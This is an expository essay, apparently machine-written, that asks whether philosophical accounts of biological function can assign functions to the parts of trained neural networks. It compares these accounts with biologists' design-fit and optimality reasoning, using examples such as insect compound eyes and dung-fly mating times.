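# Assigning functions to the parts of trained neural networks by checking how well they fit a goal

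## What does it mean to say what a part is for?

To state the function of a part is to say what the part is for. Biologists assign functions to organs, cells and genes, and engineers assign them to valves and gears. Researchers now assign them to the parts of trained neural networks, reporting, for example, that one unit detects curves or that a group of units copies a name. A network's inner structure comes from training, which automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well on a measure its developers specified. The developers do not assign functions to the inner parts, and the parts have no ancestors that natural selection favoured. It is therefore an open question whether biologists' reasoning about organs also applies to these parts.

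The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a sound. The two effects are equally regular, and doctors find the sound useful. Yet only pumping is the heart's function, and any theory of function has to explain why.

In 1959, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel tried to explain why the heart's function is to circulate blood and not to make heart sounds. As Cummins (1975) recounts in *Functional Analysis*, Hempel argued that circulation secures a condition the organism needs for its "proper working", while heart sounds do not. He also wanted the function to explain why vertebrates have hearts. This argument fails because an animal needs something to move its blood, but a mechanical pump can do that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists three things that philosophers now commonly ask of a theory of function.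 It should explain something, distinguish functions from lucky usefulness (such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses), and allow for a part that has a function but fails to perform it. Not everyone accepts the last requirement.

### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in an image or a text as a list of numbers and puts out another list, for example a score for each label that the image might deserve. The calculation runs through layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f, often one that turns negative values into zero:

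a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. It changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers record activations to find out what a neuron responds to.

Training sets the weights. The developers choose an objective, also called the loss: a number, computed on the training data, that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Gradient descent then lowers the average cost in small steps. For each weight w, the procedure works out how fast the loss L would rise if that weight rose, and moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

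w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit of some weight, and η is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.02. Each step changes all the weights at once, and the procedure repeats it many thousands of times on new samples of data. These samples come from a population of inputs called the training distribution. Developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

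The update rule does not assign a job to any neuron. According to Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, programmers typically fix the number of layers and neurons, the connections between them, the loss and the learning algorithm in advance. The rest of the structure emerges in training, and the parts take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate.

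The word "component" covers any part of a network to which someone might assign a job. Neurons are the obvious candidates. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of the information stored at that position and the ones before it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to any meaningful role. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look at more spread-out components, such as a direction in activation space (a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations) or a circuit (a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation).

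Researchers often test a proposed role by ablation. They replace a component's activation with zero, an average value, or a value from another input, then run the network again to see what it can no longer do.

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model, to predict which text accompanied a given image on the internet. Kästner and Crook describe how easily a written label can make it misclassify an object: if a piece of paper reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and text. Suppose one of these neurons responds to phones and to the word "phone". It has at least two effects. It helps CLIP pair images with the right text, and it contributes to CLIP misclassifying the labelled apple. Four accounts of function offer different ways to decide whether the second effect is part of what the neuron is for or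 a by-product, like the sound of the heart.

### Selected effects

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. Wright meant his formula to apply very widely, but this let in odd cases. A gas leak that knocks out everyone who comes to mend it is still there because it knocks people out, but nobody would call that its function.

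Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) narrowed the "because" to a process of selection. A part's selected-effect function is the effect that led a selection process to keep or copy earlier instances of that part. Earlier hearts both pumped blood and made a sound, but as far as anyone knows the sound did nothing to help animals survive, so it has no function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) reject the theory, but in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* they call it the most widely accepted historical account. Part of the theory's appeal is that it avoids backward causation, because it explains present hearts by the pumping of past hearts.

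What the CLIP neuron is for depends on whether training counts as selection. If it does, the neuron's function is whichever of its effects lowered the loss during training. Responding to written words may well have lowered it, because words in a picture often appear in the accompanying text, but making the network classify apples as phones presumably did not. The apple error would then be like the sound of the heart, a useless side effect of something useful. There is serious doubt about whether training counts as selection, because ordinary training works on a single network that leaves no offspring. Justin Garson has extended the theory to selection among the parts of one individual during its lifetime, which may or may not be enough to include training.

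Critics complain that the theory looks at the past and ignores what a part does now. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, imagine a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The trait helps at once, but under the theory it has no function until selection has acted on it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise the opposite problem, that the wings of ostriches and the eyes of certain cavefish would keep functions they no longer serve. In 1994, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only the effects that explain why selection has *recently* maintained a trait. Paul Griffiths proposed a similar limit, a period long enough for a useless trait to have started to regress. These amendments deal with the ostrich and the cavefish, but the bacterium's new ability still has no function on its first day, and a defender of the theory has to accept that result.

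There is also a practical objection to defining functions by selection history. In *Teleological Functions*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out that a trait's selection history is typically unknown and perhaps unknowable, which makes it awkward to build into the concepts of a working science. If training is a kind of selection, this objection is weaker for networks than for brains, because a developer who kept checkpoints and training data can go back and measure what a component did at each stage.

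### Causal roles

Cummins held that functions explain the behaviour of a larger system. An investigator picks a capacity of the system, such as delivering oxygen to the tissues, and breaks it down into simpler capacities of the parts. The causal-role function of a part is its contribution to the capacity under analysis. Cummins rejected the assumption, which he found in Hempel, Wright and nearly everyone else, that a thing's function explains why it is there. He argued that what the heart does cannot explain the presence of hearts, any more than the length of a shadow explains the height of the building that casts it.

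The account works well for parts that have a backup. Cummins points out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although his right kidney could normally manage without it. Similarly, ablating a network component may do no visible damage if another component can take over its work, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the ablated component had no role.

Whether the heart's sound has a function depends on what we are trying to explain. It has no function in an analysis of circulation, because it contributes nothing to circulation, but it has an important one in an analysis of how a doctor can detect a faulty valve from outside the chest. The CLIP neuron's role also depends on what we are trying to explain. When we explain how CLIP pairs pictures with text, the neuron's role is to signal phones in either form. When we explain why CLIP takes the labelled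 apple for a phone, its role is to let a written word count as evidence for an object.

The main objection to the causal-role account is that it counts too many things as functions. Dong and Piccinini observe that neurons in the brain both transmit signals and give off heat, and they argue that the account makes both of these functions because neurons do both. This is too strong, because heat is a causal-role function only within the analysis of a capacity it contributes to, such as keeping the skull warm, and not within an analysis of perception. The objection still applies to the choice of capacity. Whether a part contributes to a capacity is a matter of fact, but the investigator chooses which capacity to analyse, and the account gives no reason to prefer the capacity to stay alive over the capacity to fall ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can analyse a part's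 contribution to disease or death in the same way. Some philosophers find this too far removed from biological practice. Others count it as a strength, and anyone who has to find out why a network fails will tend to agree with them.

Williams and colleagues similarly reject the idea that a neural network has one true division into parts. They hold that people who want to control its outputs may need a different division from people who want to understand how it generalises. Most published claims about what network components do make good sense as causal-role claims. An ablation experiment measures a component's contribution to a capacity that the experimenter selected, and on the causal-role account that contribution is enough to give the component a function.

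### Contributions to a goal

The third account ties functions to goals. Corey Maley and Piccinini set out a version of it in a 2017 paper. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Piccinini's post announcing it, defines teleological functions as stable causal contributions to the objective goals of organisms that belong to a biological population. Dong and Piccinini name survival, development, reproduction and helping others as such goals. Pumping blood contributes to survival and development. The heart's sound contributes to none of the four goals, so it is not a function, regardless of the history of hearts. The account also gives the right result for the sugar-digesting bacterium, because its new ability contributes to survival from the start.

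The contribution has to be regular and come from a type of part. Dong and Piccinini describe a person whose headache sends him to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saved his life, but headaches do not have the function of saving people from bombs. The requirement is easy to apply to hearts, since there are billions of them, but harder to apply to a neuron in one trained network. The neuron's effects are regular across inputs, but it may be the only one of its type. Andrew Rubner's related proposal in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* also defines functions by type, as typical ways in which items of a type contribute to a containing system's ability to do something. Deciding what is typical of a part therefore requires first deciding what else belongs to its type.

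One question for this account is whose goals count, and why. A host's intestine regularly contributes to a tapeworm's goals as well as the host's. Dong and Piccinini reply that biological goals are objective, because populations of organisms must pursue them to continue existing and an observer does not get to choose them. An organ's function is its contribution to the goals of organisms, chiefly the organism it belongs to. Including contributions to other organisms' goals makes this slightly less clear, but the reply is good enough for hearts and lungs.

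This account is much less helpful for networks. CLIP is not an organism and belongs to no biological population, so on this account its parts can only contribute to the goals of people, and those goals differ. A shopper who wants apples identified as apples gets nothing from the neuron's response to the paper label, but an archivist who wants to find every picture related to phones, including advertisements and shop signs, benefits a good deal from it. The training objective is another candidate for the goal, but an odd one, because developers usually adopt a loss as a means to a useful model, not for its own sake. A lower loss does not always make a model more useful. For example, a language model that predicts common spelling mistakes will lower its loss on ordinary internet text, but most of its users would prefer that it spelled correctly.

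### Designers and users

Tools have functions too, and these seem to come from the purposes of the people who make or use them. Cummins gives the example of a sundial's gnomon, the piece that casts the shadow. It makes sense to say that the gnomon is there because it shows the time, since a person put it there for that reason. Strictly, though, it is there because the designer *believed* it would show the time, which is equally true of the gnomon on a badly built sundial.

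Cummins then changes the story so that a large stone falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic of the zodiac, and the local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. Their use gives the stone a function, just as regular use as a doorstop gives a function to a block of wood. But this function does not explain how the stone got there. Similarly, the heart's sound has a diagnostic use because doctors listen to it, but that use does not explain why hearts make the sound.

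Networks are artefacts, and some of their parts have functions that their designers intended. Engineers put attention heads into the transformer to move information between positions, so the attention head as a type of unit has that function by design. But nobody put the CLIP neuron there to respond to the word "phone", and nobody knew about neurons of this kind until researchers went looking for them. A defender of designers' intentions can answer that the developers wanted whatever parts would lower the loss, and ran a procedure to find them. That is true, but it gives every useful component the same function of helping to lower the loss, while a researcher wants to know what each one does towards that end.

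Users can still give a learned component a function after training. An engineer who uses a neuron's activation to trigger an alarm has given the neuron a function, as the villagers did with the stone. That function may be unrelated to what the neuron contributes inside the network.

### What makes it a function, and what shows that it is one

Disputes about function often confuse two questions. The first is what makes it true that the heart is for pumping. Competing answers include its history of selection, its role in circulation and its contribution to survival. The second question is how anyone can tell that the heart is for pumping and not, for example, for heating the blood.

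In 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin's theory, William Harvey wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities of the body. García-Valdecasas and Deacon repeat a standard objection that if functions are selected effects, Harvey could not have identified the heart's function, and it was mere luck that the effect he observed was also the one selection had favoured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan replies that her theory says what functions are in terms of modern evolutionary biology, not what people had in mind when they used the word. This is a reasonable defence if those two questions are kept separate. People could tell water from other liquids long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and Harvey could likewise have good evidence of a function without knowing what made it one. The effect he observed also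 matched the selected one for a reason, since selection tends to keep organs that do something useful well.

Cummins found a similar confusion in how people reason about plants. A botanist who observes photosynthesis can infer that the plant contains chlorophyll, because the best explanation of photosynthesis involves chlorophyll. This inference is a sound reason to believe the chlorophyll is there, but it does not explain how the chlorophyll got there.

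Design-fit analysis answers the question about evidence. The investigator works out what a good solution to a task would look like under the known constraints, then compares the structure with that solution. A close match is evidence that the structure is for the task, but it does not make that true. The stone in the mosaic is well suited to telling the time, but a visitor who inferred from this that someone had built a sundial would be wrong. Cummins also gives the example of a bowl-shaped hollow in a rock that holds holy water. The hollow suits this use almost perfectly, even though it was made by a glacier.

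How much a match proves therefore depends on a further premise, which varies with the account of function. On a selected-effects account, we need to know that the process that shaped the part tends to produce good solutions to the task. On a goal-based account, we need to know that the part does this work regularly and that the work serves the goal. On a causal-role account, the match only suggests a function, which experiments on the working system can confirm or refute. If the function comes from a designer, the match counts as evidence only if a designer had that task in mind.

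One can hold more than one of these accounts. Some philosophers, including Millikan and Godfrey-Smith, have argued that biology uses one notion of function to explain why a trait is present and another to explain how it contributes to what the organism can do. The same division would suit networks, since a researcher could show that a component plays a causal role today and leave open whether training kept it for that role. But because both claims use the word "function", readers may take evidence of the causal role as evidence that training kept the component for it.

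### Proposals to treat networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook make the most direct case for applying the methods of biology to neural networks. Their premise is that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied "through the same lens as biological organisms" and not merely as technical artefacts. Much work on explaining AI applies one tool to one decision, such as showing which features of an input influenced the outcome. Kästner and Crook want to explain how the whole system works, and they recommend three steps from the life sciences. Researchers break a capacity down into sub-functions, assign each sub-function to a part that might carry it out, and then try to put the system back together from what they have learned.

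Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, by Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*. For each neuron in the first five layers, the researchers generated an image that activates it strongly. They sorted the neurons into families by what these images showed, and one family seemed to respond to curves. Photographs gave the same result. To check whether the neurons responded only to a handful of curved objects, the researchers tested them with synthetic shapes and found that colour and fill made no difference. They then traced the connections back to the input. In the resulting circuit, which involves around 50,000 weights and other adjustable numbers, small edge detectors combine into line detectors, which combine with early curve detectors to form the later curve detectors. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of an empty network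 by hand to follow this scheme, and the hand-made detectors responded to test images very much as the trained ones did.

This is strong evidence about how the curve detectors work, because a network built from a wrong scheme would probably have behaved differently. The comparison that Kästner and Crook report is about how the detectors respond, and it doesn't show what those responses contribute to naming the objects in a picture.

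Kästner and Crook also answer several objections to the comparison with organisms. One is that neuroscience has not explained the brain after decades of work, so its methods are a poor model. They reply that researchers studying networks have advantages that biologists lack, because these researchers know the architecture, the training data, the objective and every weight, and can make any intervention with complete precision. Another objection is that networks do not divide into parts with distinct roles. Kästner and Crook answer that this is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how far a given network divides only by trying to divide it. Both replies are sensible, and the first is especially useful for design-fit analysis, because a network's developers have written down at least one candidate for the problem it solves, whereas a biologist has to reconstruct the problem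 that an organ solved.

They do not argue for any account of what makes a role a function. They describe a functionally relevant component as any structure that "serves to achieve a specific function within a system", which takes the notion of function for granted. They also limit their comparison with biology to research strategies. One can accept every experiment on the curve detectors, and agree that biologists' strategies suit networks, but still deny that the detectors are *for* anything in the sense in which the heart is for pumping. Their evidence establishes causal roles, but they do not ask whether training supplies a history of selection, or whose goals a curve detector serves.

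Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), builds on their work and takes the further step. He adds an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, each a combination of neuron activations. Individual features responded to, for example, DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features easier to interpret, and activating particular features changed the model's output in predictable ways. As with the curve detectors, these results concern what the features respond to and what they cause.

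Rabiza then calls deep networks "teleofunctional mechanisms", meaning mechanisms defined by their purposes. Drawing on an earlier book by Piccinini, he reasons that computing systems are designed to compute, that is, to manipulate variables according to rules, and that deep networks do this. Their organised parts perform functions, and the joint activity of the parts makes up the capacities of the whole. To judge whether a network fulfils its teleological function, a researcher must break it down into its components and see what they contribute.

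Even if networks exist to compute, that purpose is too general to determine what a particular component is for. An untrained network with random weights also manipulates numbers according to rules, as does a network that classifies every image wrongly, so both fulfil it. Rabiza would need a more specific purpose, such as labelling images correctly, and would need to say whose purpose it is. He does not argue for one, or show how a purpose that belongs to the whole network passes down to parts that nobody designed. The goal-contribution account that Piccinini developed with Maley would let him appeal to the goals of developers or users, but he would then have to deal with the disagreements between them.

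Rabiza compares neural networks with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes letters on it. Rabiza quotes Piccinini's remark that its parts have functions even though it exists only as mathematics. This is true because whoever defines the machine says that the tape stores letters. But the mathematical definition of CLIP consists of a list of weights and a rule for combining them, and doesn't include recognising phones as the function of any neuron.

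## How do biologists test whether a structure fits a purpose?

People compared organs with their tasks long before anyone had a theory of evolution. In the second century, the physician Galen's *On the Use of the Parts* explained the structure of each body part by what it does for the whole organism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. William Paley reasoned similarly in 1802 and concluded that a benevolent creator had designed living things. Darwin gave biologists another explanation of why organs suit their tasks, but they kept making the comparison. In *A Relic of Design*, Ratti and Germain argue that physiologists still treat organisms as if someone had engineered them, and that biology would do better to drop the word "function". A less drastic response is to make the comparison strict enough to rule out a proposed function when it is wrong.

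In biology, a design-fit analysis has five steps:

1. Name the task that the structure might be for, such as seeing fine detail.
2. List the constraints, meaning the things that the animal cannot change, such as the wavelength of light.
3. Work out what the best design, or at least a good one, would look like under those constraints.
4. Compare the real structure with that design.
5. Use the same reasoning to predict something about other species, other individuals or changed conditions, and check the prediction.

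The evolutionary biologist George Williams gave the classic account of how to judge whether a structure fits a purpose in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He thought that his colleagues called traits adaptations too freely, often because the traits helped the animal. A flying fish that leaves the water must return to it or die, but gravity explains why it comes down. A fox that walks to a henhouse through deep snow packs down a path, which makes its next trip easier, but its paws are not especially suited to packing snow. Williams looked instead for economy, precision and efficiency. A structure with these qualities does its task well, with little waste, and matches the details of the task too closely for chance to be a reasonable explanation. The vertebrate eye easily meets this standard. Its cornea and lens are transparent and bend light by the right amount, and its retina lies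 where the image is sharp.

This standard works well for eyes, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it, including how precise a match has to be. Biologists who wanted a firmer answer turned to mathematics.

### Optimality models

Biologists can use an optimality model to calculate a value for the best design, then compare it with the real value. They specify a set of options, a quantity that the best option would maximise, and the constraints that connect the options to that quantity.

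Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies is a simple case, although it concerns a behaviour and not an organ. Males wait around fresh cowpats for females. A male who mates for longer fertilises more of the eggs, because his sperm displace those of earlier males, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If c is the rate at which he transfers sperm, the share of the eggs that he fertilises after t minutes is 1 − e^(−ct). He also needs some time, τ, to find and guard each female. His average rate of gain is therefore

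(1 − e^(−ct)) / (t + τ)

and he does best to stop when another minute with the same female would add less than this average. Parker's field measurements gave a best time of about 41 minutes. Real matings lasted about 36.

The model also applies to males of different sizes. Charnov and Parker report in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem* that larger males transfer sperm faster and mate for a shorter time, so c times t stays at about 2.2. The last male to mate therefore fertilises about 89% of the eggs, whatever his size. In the formula above, keeping c times t constant is optimal only if larger males also need proportionately less time between matings, which an observer can check with a stopwatch.

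In a 1990 review, Parker and John Maynard Smith wrote that such models are meant to help biologists understand particular adaptations. A modeller assumes that selection has produced the best available option, and uses that assumption to test ideas about the constraints and about what selection has maximised. A good fit is not meant as proof that natural selection produces optimal animals in general. On this view, the gap between 36 and 41 minutes is a reason to look for something missing from the dung fly model.

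### The facets of insect eyes

In 1952 the physiologist Horace Barlow applied this kind of reasoning to the insect eye. *The design of compound eyes* (2010) recounts that he asked readers to "imagine the problems concerned in designing an eye for an insect", then worked out how the sharpness of such an eye depends on its size.

An insect's compound eye is a dome covered with small lenses called facets. In the type Barlow considered, each facet collects light from its own direction and supplies one dot of the image. The task is to see as much detail as possible. The eye's radius, R, and the wavelength of light, λ, are the constraints, and the facet width, D, is free to vary.

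Narrower facets place the dots closer together but blur each one more. More of them fit on the dome, and neighbouring facets point about D/R apart (in radians, where one radian is about 57 degrees), so halving their width halves the angle between the dots. Varela remarks that, at first glance, facets could shrink until an insect saw as finely as an animal with a single large lens. Diffraction prevents this, because light spreads out when it passes through a small opening. This spreading blurs each dot over an angle of about λ/D, which grows as the facet shrinks.

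Take an eye with a radius of 1 millimetre and light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Facets 40 micrometres wide would blur each dot over only 0.7 degrees, but the dots would be 2.3 degrees apart, and the insect would miss detail between them. Facets 10 micrometres wide would put the dots 0.6 degrees apart, but each would blur over 2.9 degrees, so neighbouring facets would receive almost the same light. The best compromise is roughly where the two angles are equal:

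D/R = λ/D, so D² = λR and D = √(λR)

For this eye the answer is √(0.5 × 1000), or about 22 micrometres. The dots are then about 1.3 degrees apart, nearly eighty times coarser than good human vision.

The physicist Richard Feynman repeated the calculation for a bee in his lectures. With a radius of 3 millimetres and a wavelength of 0.4 micrometres, he got 35 micrometres, and the book he consulted gave the real width as 30. That agreement is impressive for such a short calculation, but the exact number depends on fairly arbitrary choices. The usual criterion for a round lens, given in the textbook section *Resolution*, makes the blur 1.22 times larger and raises the best width in the 1-millimetre eye from 22 to 25 micrometres. A different rule, that an eye needs two rows of facets for each pair of light and dark stripes, lowers it to 16.

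In all these versions, facet width should rise with the square root of the eye's radius, so an eye with four times the radius of another should have facets twice as wide. If facets grew in proportion to the eye, they would be four times as wide, and if all insects had facets of the same size, the width would not change. Barlow measured 27 species of bees, wasps and their relatives, and found that facet width rose roughly with the square root of eye size. This is better evidence than the match for a single bee, because the rival explanations predict something different.

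Many insects have facets wider than the calculated optimum. To compare eyes of different sizes, researchers multiply the width of a facet by the angle between neighbouring facets. For square facets, diffraction sets a lower limit of about 0.25 micrometres on this product. The sand wasp *Bembix*, which hovers in bright sunshine while it hunts, comes close, at about 0.3 micrometres in the forward-facing part of its eye. The housefly's value is about 4.5 times the diffraction limit.

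The simple model leaves out the amount of light and the animal's movement. At dusk, a narrow facet would catch too little light to give a reliable signal, so a wider one works better. When a fly turns fast, the image smears before its receptors have finished responding, so the fly would gain little from finer facets. Calculations that include both factors show that an eye near the diffraction limit is best only for an animal that is active in the brightest sunlight and has a part of the eye where the image moves slowly. This description fits the sand wasp but not the housefly. Across species, insects that are active in bright light also have the lower values.

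The model also leaves out the resources that light-sensitive cells require. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* examines how an animal with limited resources should divide them between lenses and receptors. A facet that is too wide or too narrow for sharp vision alone might be the right width once the calculation includes what the receptors require.

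Biologists can also test the square-root rule by comparing individuals of the same species, and the results are mixed. The rule implies that a larger eye should have both more facets and wider ones. According to *Bumblebee visual allometry results in locally improved resolution and globally improved sensitivity*, this is true of bumblebees and some ants, but in several other ant species larger individuals mainly have more facets, with little increase in width. One untested explanation is that the small ants already have wider facets than diffraction requires, so a larger ant can see more detail just by having more of them.

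### A neuron in the fly's eye

A design-fit analysis can also apply to what a single cell does. *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) compared the responses of a neuron in the fly's eye with the scenes flies see. The neuron receives signals from the light-sensitive cells, and its voltage changes smoothly with contrast, meaning how much brighter or darker something is than its surroundings. Because the voltage has a limited range and fluctuates a little at random, the neuron has a limited number of distinguishable responses to cover all the contrasts the fly meets.

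Von der Twer (2001) explains that it makes sense for a cell to use its responses to draw finer distinctions where inputs are common, even if this means coarser ones where they are rare. Laughlin's criterion was that the cell should carry as much information as possible, which means using every response equally often. For example, a cell with four distinguishable responses carries an average of 2 bits of information per response if it uses each a quarter of the time, but only about 1.4 bits if it gives one response 70% of the time and each of the others 10%.

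Equal use determines the whole response curve. For a contrast s, the best response is

r(s) = r_max × (the fraction of natural contrasts below s)

where r_max is the full range of the response. The curve is steep where contrasts are common and nearly flat where they are rare. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural settings, including lakeside vegetation, and calculated this curve from them. He then showed flies sudden changes in contrast and recorded the neuron's response. The recorded responses lay very close to the calculated curve.

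The agreement is convincing partly because the prediction came from measurements of vegetation, which Laughlin could not adjust to suit the cell. The S-shape of the calculated curve proves little by itself, because almost any cell whose voltage levels off at both ends has an S-shaped response. The evidence is that the calculated and measured curves agree in where they rise and how steeply. The criterion also gives all contrasts equal weight, although a rare dark speck might matter more to the fly because it could be a predator.

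A stronger test is to change the inputs and see whether the response curve changes with them. When experimenters changed the spread of speeds shown to another fly neuron, which responds to motion, its response curve stretched or shrank in the way that would carry the most information. In fruit flies, recordings show that the type of cell Laughlin studied becomes more sensitive to under-represented signals within seconds. A voltage that only levelled off at fixed limits would not produce these adjustments.

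### By-products and untested stories

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, published by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin in 1979, is the best-known attack on this style of reasoning. Setting a dome on rounded arches unavoidably creates tapering triangular spaces called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so neatly that a visitor might wrongly suppose the architect put the spaces there for the mosaics.

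Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake by dividing an animal into traits and looking for the advantage of each, although some traits exist only because of how the rest of the body grows. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something. But those legs may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs, in which case no use explains why they are small.

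They also objected that when one story about a trait's advantage turned out to be wrong, biologists would often propose another without considering that the trait might have no advantage. Plausibility was the only test, and a plausible story is easy to find. For example, the feathers of early dinosaurs could have served for display or for keeping warm, but the fact that feathers suit both purposes doesn't show which one mattered.

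Barlow's calculation differs from such stories because the facets could easily have turned out the wrong size. Light and movement are more suspect, since they were added later and explain why some eyes don't fit, but they are legitimate because researchers can measure an insect's turning speed and the brightness of its habitat without looking at its facets, and because these factors also predict which other species will have wide facets. The proposed explanation for the ants has not yet passed such a test.

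### Structure and performance

George Lauder, who studies how fish feed and swim, raised a different worry in his essay *The Argument from Design* (1996). He thought that biologists often can't tell what a part does from its shape. Two fish with almost identical jaws might feed differently because their nerves activate the jaw muscles in a different order, which an anatomist couldn't learn from the skulls alone. He also doubted that an engineer's idea of good design is a safe guide to what selection has favoured. Selection acts on whole animals, and a part that serves several tasks may be a poor design for each one separately.

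Lauder's remedy was to measure performance in the living animal. This is fairly easy for eyes, because many insects turn to follow moving stripes. An experimenter can narrow the stripes until the insect stops responding, then compare the narrowest stripes it followed with the finest detail its facets can resolve. Laughlin's study already meets Lauder's standard, since he recorded the neuron's responses rather than inferring them from the cell's shape.

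The criticism is harder to answer for extinct animals, whose performance no one can measure. Biologists can still draw cautious conclusions about them, because structure is much more closely linked to performance in some organs than in others. For example, a narrow lens blurs light regardless of what the nerves behind it do.

### What an optimality model assumes

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, found that both sides of the dispute failed to distinguish between three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that natural selection played some part in a trait's evolution, which they think is true of most traits. A stronger claim is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection alone is enough to explain the trait, and that the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the alternatives that could realistically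 have arisen. They define adaptationism as the view that the strongest claim is true of most traits above the molecular level.

Selection can be important without producing the best result. Suppose animals with two different versions of a gene do better than animals with two copies of the same version. Selection will then keep both versions in the population, but it cannot give every animal the best combination, because some offspring of parents with both versions inherit two copies of the same one.

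An optimality model leaves out chance, mutation, migration and genetic obstacles like this one, but biologists can use it without believing that these things never happen. If its predictions fit the data, that is evidence that these factors made little difference to the trait. The model also doesn't assume that anything imaginable could have evolved. An elephant's legs may be as good as an elephant's legs could be, even though it would escape predators more easily if it could fly.

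Orzack and Sober also answer the complaint that no evidence could refute adaptationism, because its defenders can replace each failed model with another. They point out that people can invent stories about chance and by-products just as easily, and they propose testing particular models and counting how many succeed. They disagree with biologists who say that these models do not test optimality. A model may fail because the biologist misunderstood the constraints, but it may also fail because the trait is not optimal.

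Some biologists ask for more rigour than most studies provide. One book said that predictions about the sex ratios of a parasitic wasp were met with "incredible precision", while another author saw a great deal of scatter in the same data. Neither verdict means much unless the investigator decides beforehand how large a discrepancy counts as failure. The dung fly study has the same problem, because people can disagree about whether the observed 36 minutes is close to the predicted 41.

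Orzack and Sober also want data on individuals, because a population's average behavior can match a model's prediction even when its members' behavior does not. A female digger wasp either digs her own nest or enters one that another female has dug, and she makes this choice about a dozen times in her six-week adult life. A model predicted the best mixture of the two. In a New Hampshire population, the observed mixture did not differ significantly from the prediction. This could have happened even if some wasps always dug and others always entered, with no single wasp behaving optimally. But individuals did not differ significantly in their mixtures. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. Orzack and Sober knew of only two sets of studies in evolutionary biology with the data to make this kind of distinction.

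Biologists can also watch selection approach a calculated optimum. In an experiment published in 2002, Rafael Ibarra and colleagues calculated the fastest growth on glycerol that the metabolism of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* would allow. The bacteria grew more slowly at first, but reached the predicted rate after about 40 days of evolution in the laboratory. Bacteria in a flask have huge populations and a simple task, so biologists can infer little from this result about how close a wasp or an elephant will get to an optimum.

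Biologists can show what a structure is for without showing that it is optimal. The facets of an insect's eye are for seeing detail if selection for sharper vision had an important influence on their size, even if that size is not the best possible. The square-root trend across species is good evidence of that influence, although the housefly is far from the diffraction limit.

### When the inference is strong

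A match between a structure and a task is strong evidence of function when these conditions hold:

- There is evidence, apart from the structure itself, that the animal or its ancestors faced the task.
- The constraints come from physics or from separate measurements, and the investigator has not adjusted them to improve the match.
- The investigator decides before the comparison what would count as a mismatch.
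- Other tasks, and explanations that treat the structure as a by-product, predict something different.
- The same reasoning succeeds in cases that played no part in building the model, such as new species or altered conditions.
- Someone has measured what the structure does in a working animal, or physics leaves little doubt about it.
- The process that produced the structure could have improved it for this task, which for natural selection requires heritable differences that affected survival or reproduction, and enough generations to act on them.

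## Is training by gradient descent enough like natural selection to give parts functions?

Natural selection improves an organ by acting on heritable differences among many animals over many generations. Gradient descent usually changes the weights of a single network directly. Whether it can give the network's parts selected-effect functions depends on how similar to natural selection a process must be to produce such functions.

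### Selection without offspring

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait can have a function without reproducing. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused it either to reproduce more than the alternatives in its population or just to persist better than they did (what he calls "differential retention").

Garson's main example is the synapse, the connection between a nerve cell and another cell. Synapses have no offspring, but some survive at the expense of others. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one still does, because its connection outcompetes the rest. In his view, the surviving synapse's function is to do whatever led it to survive.

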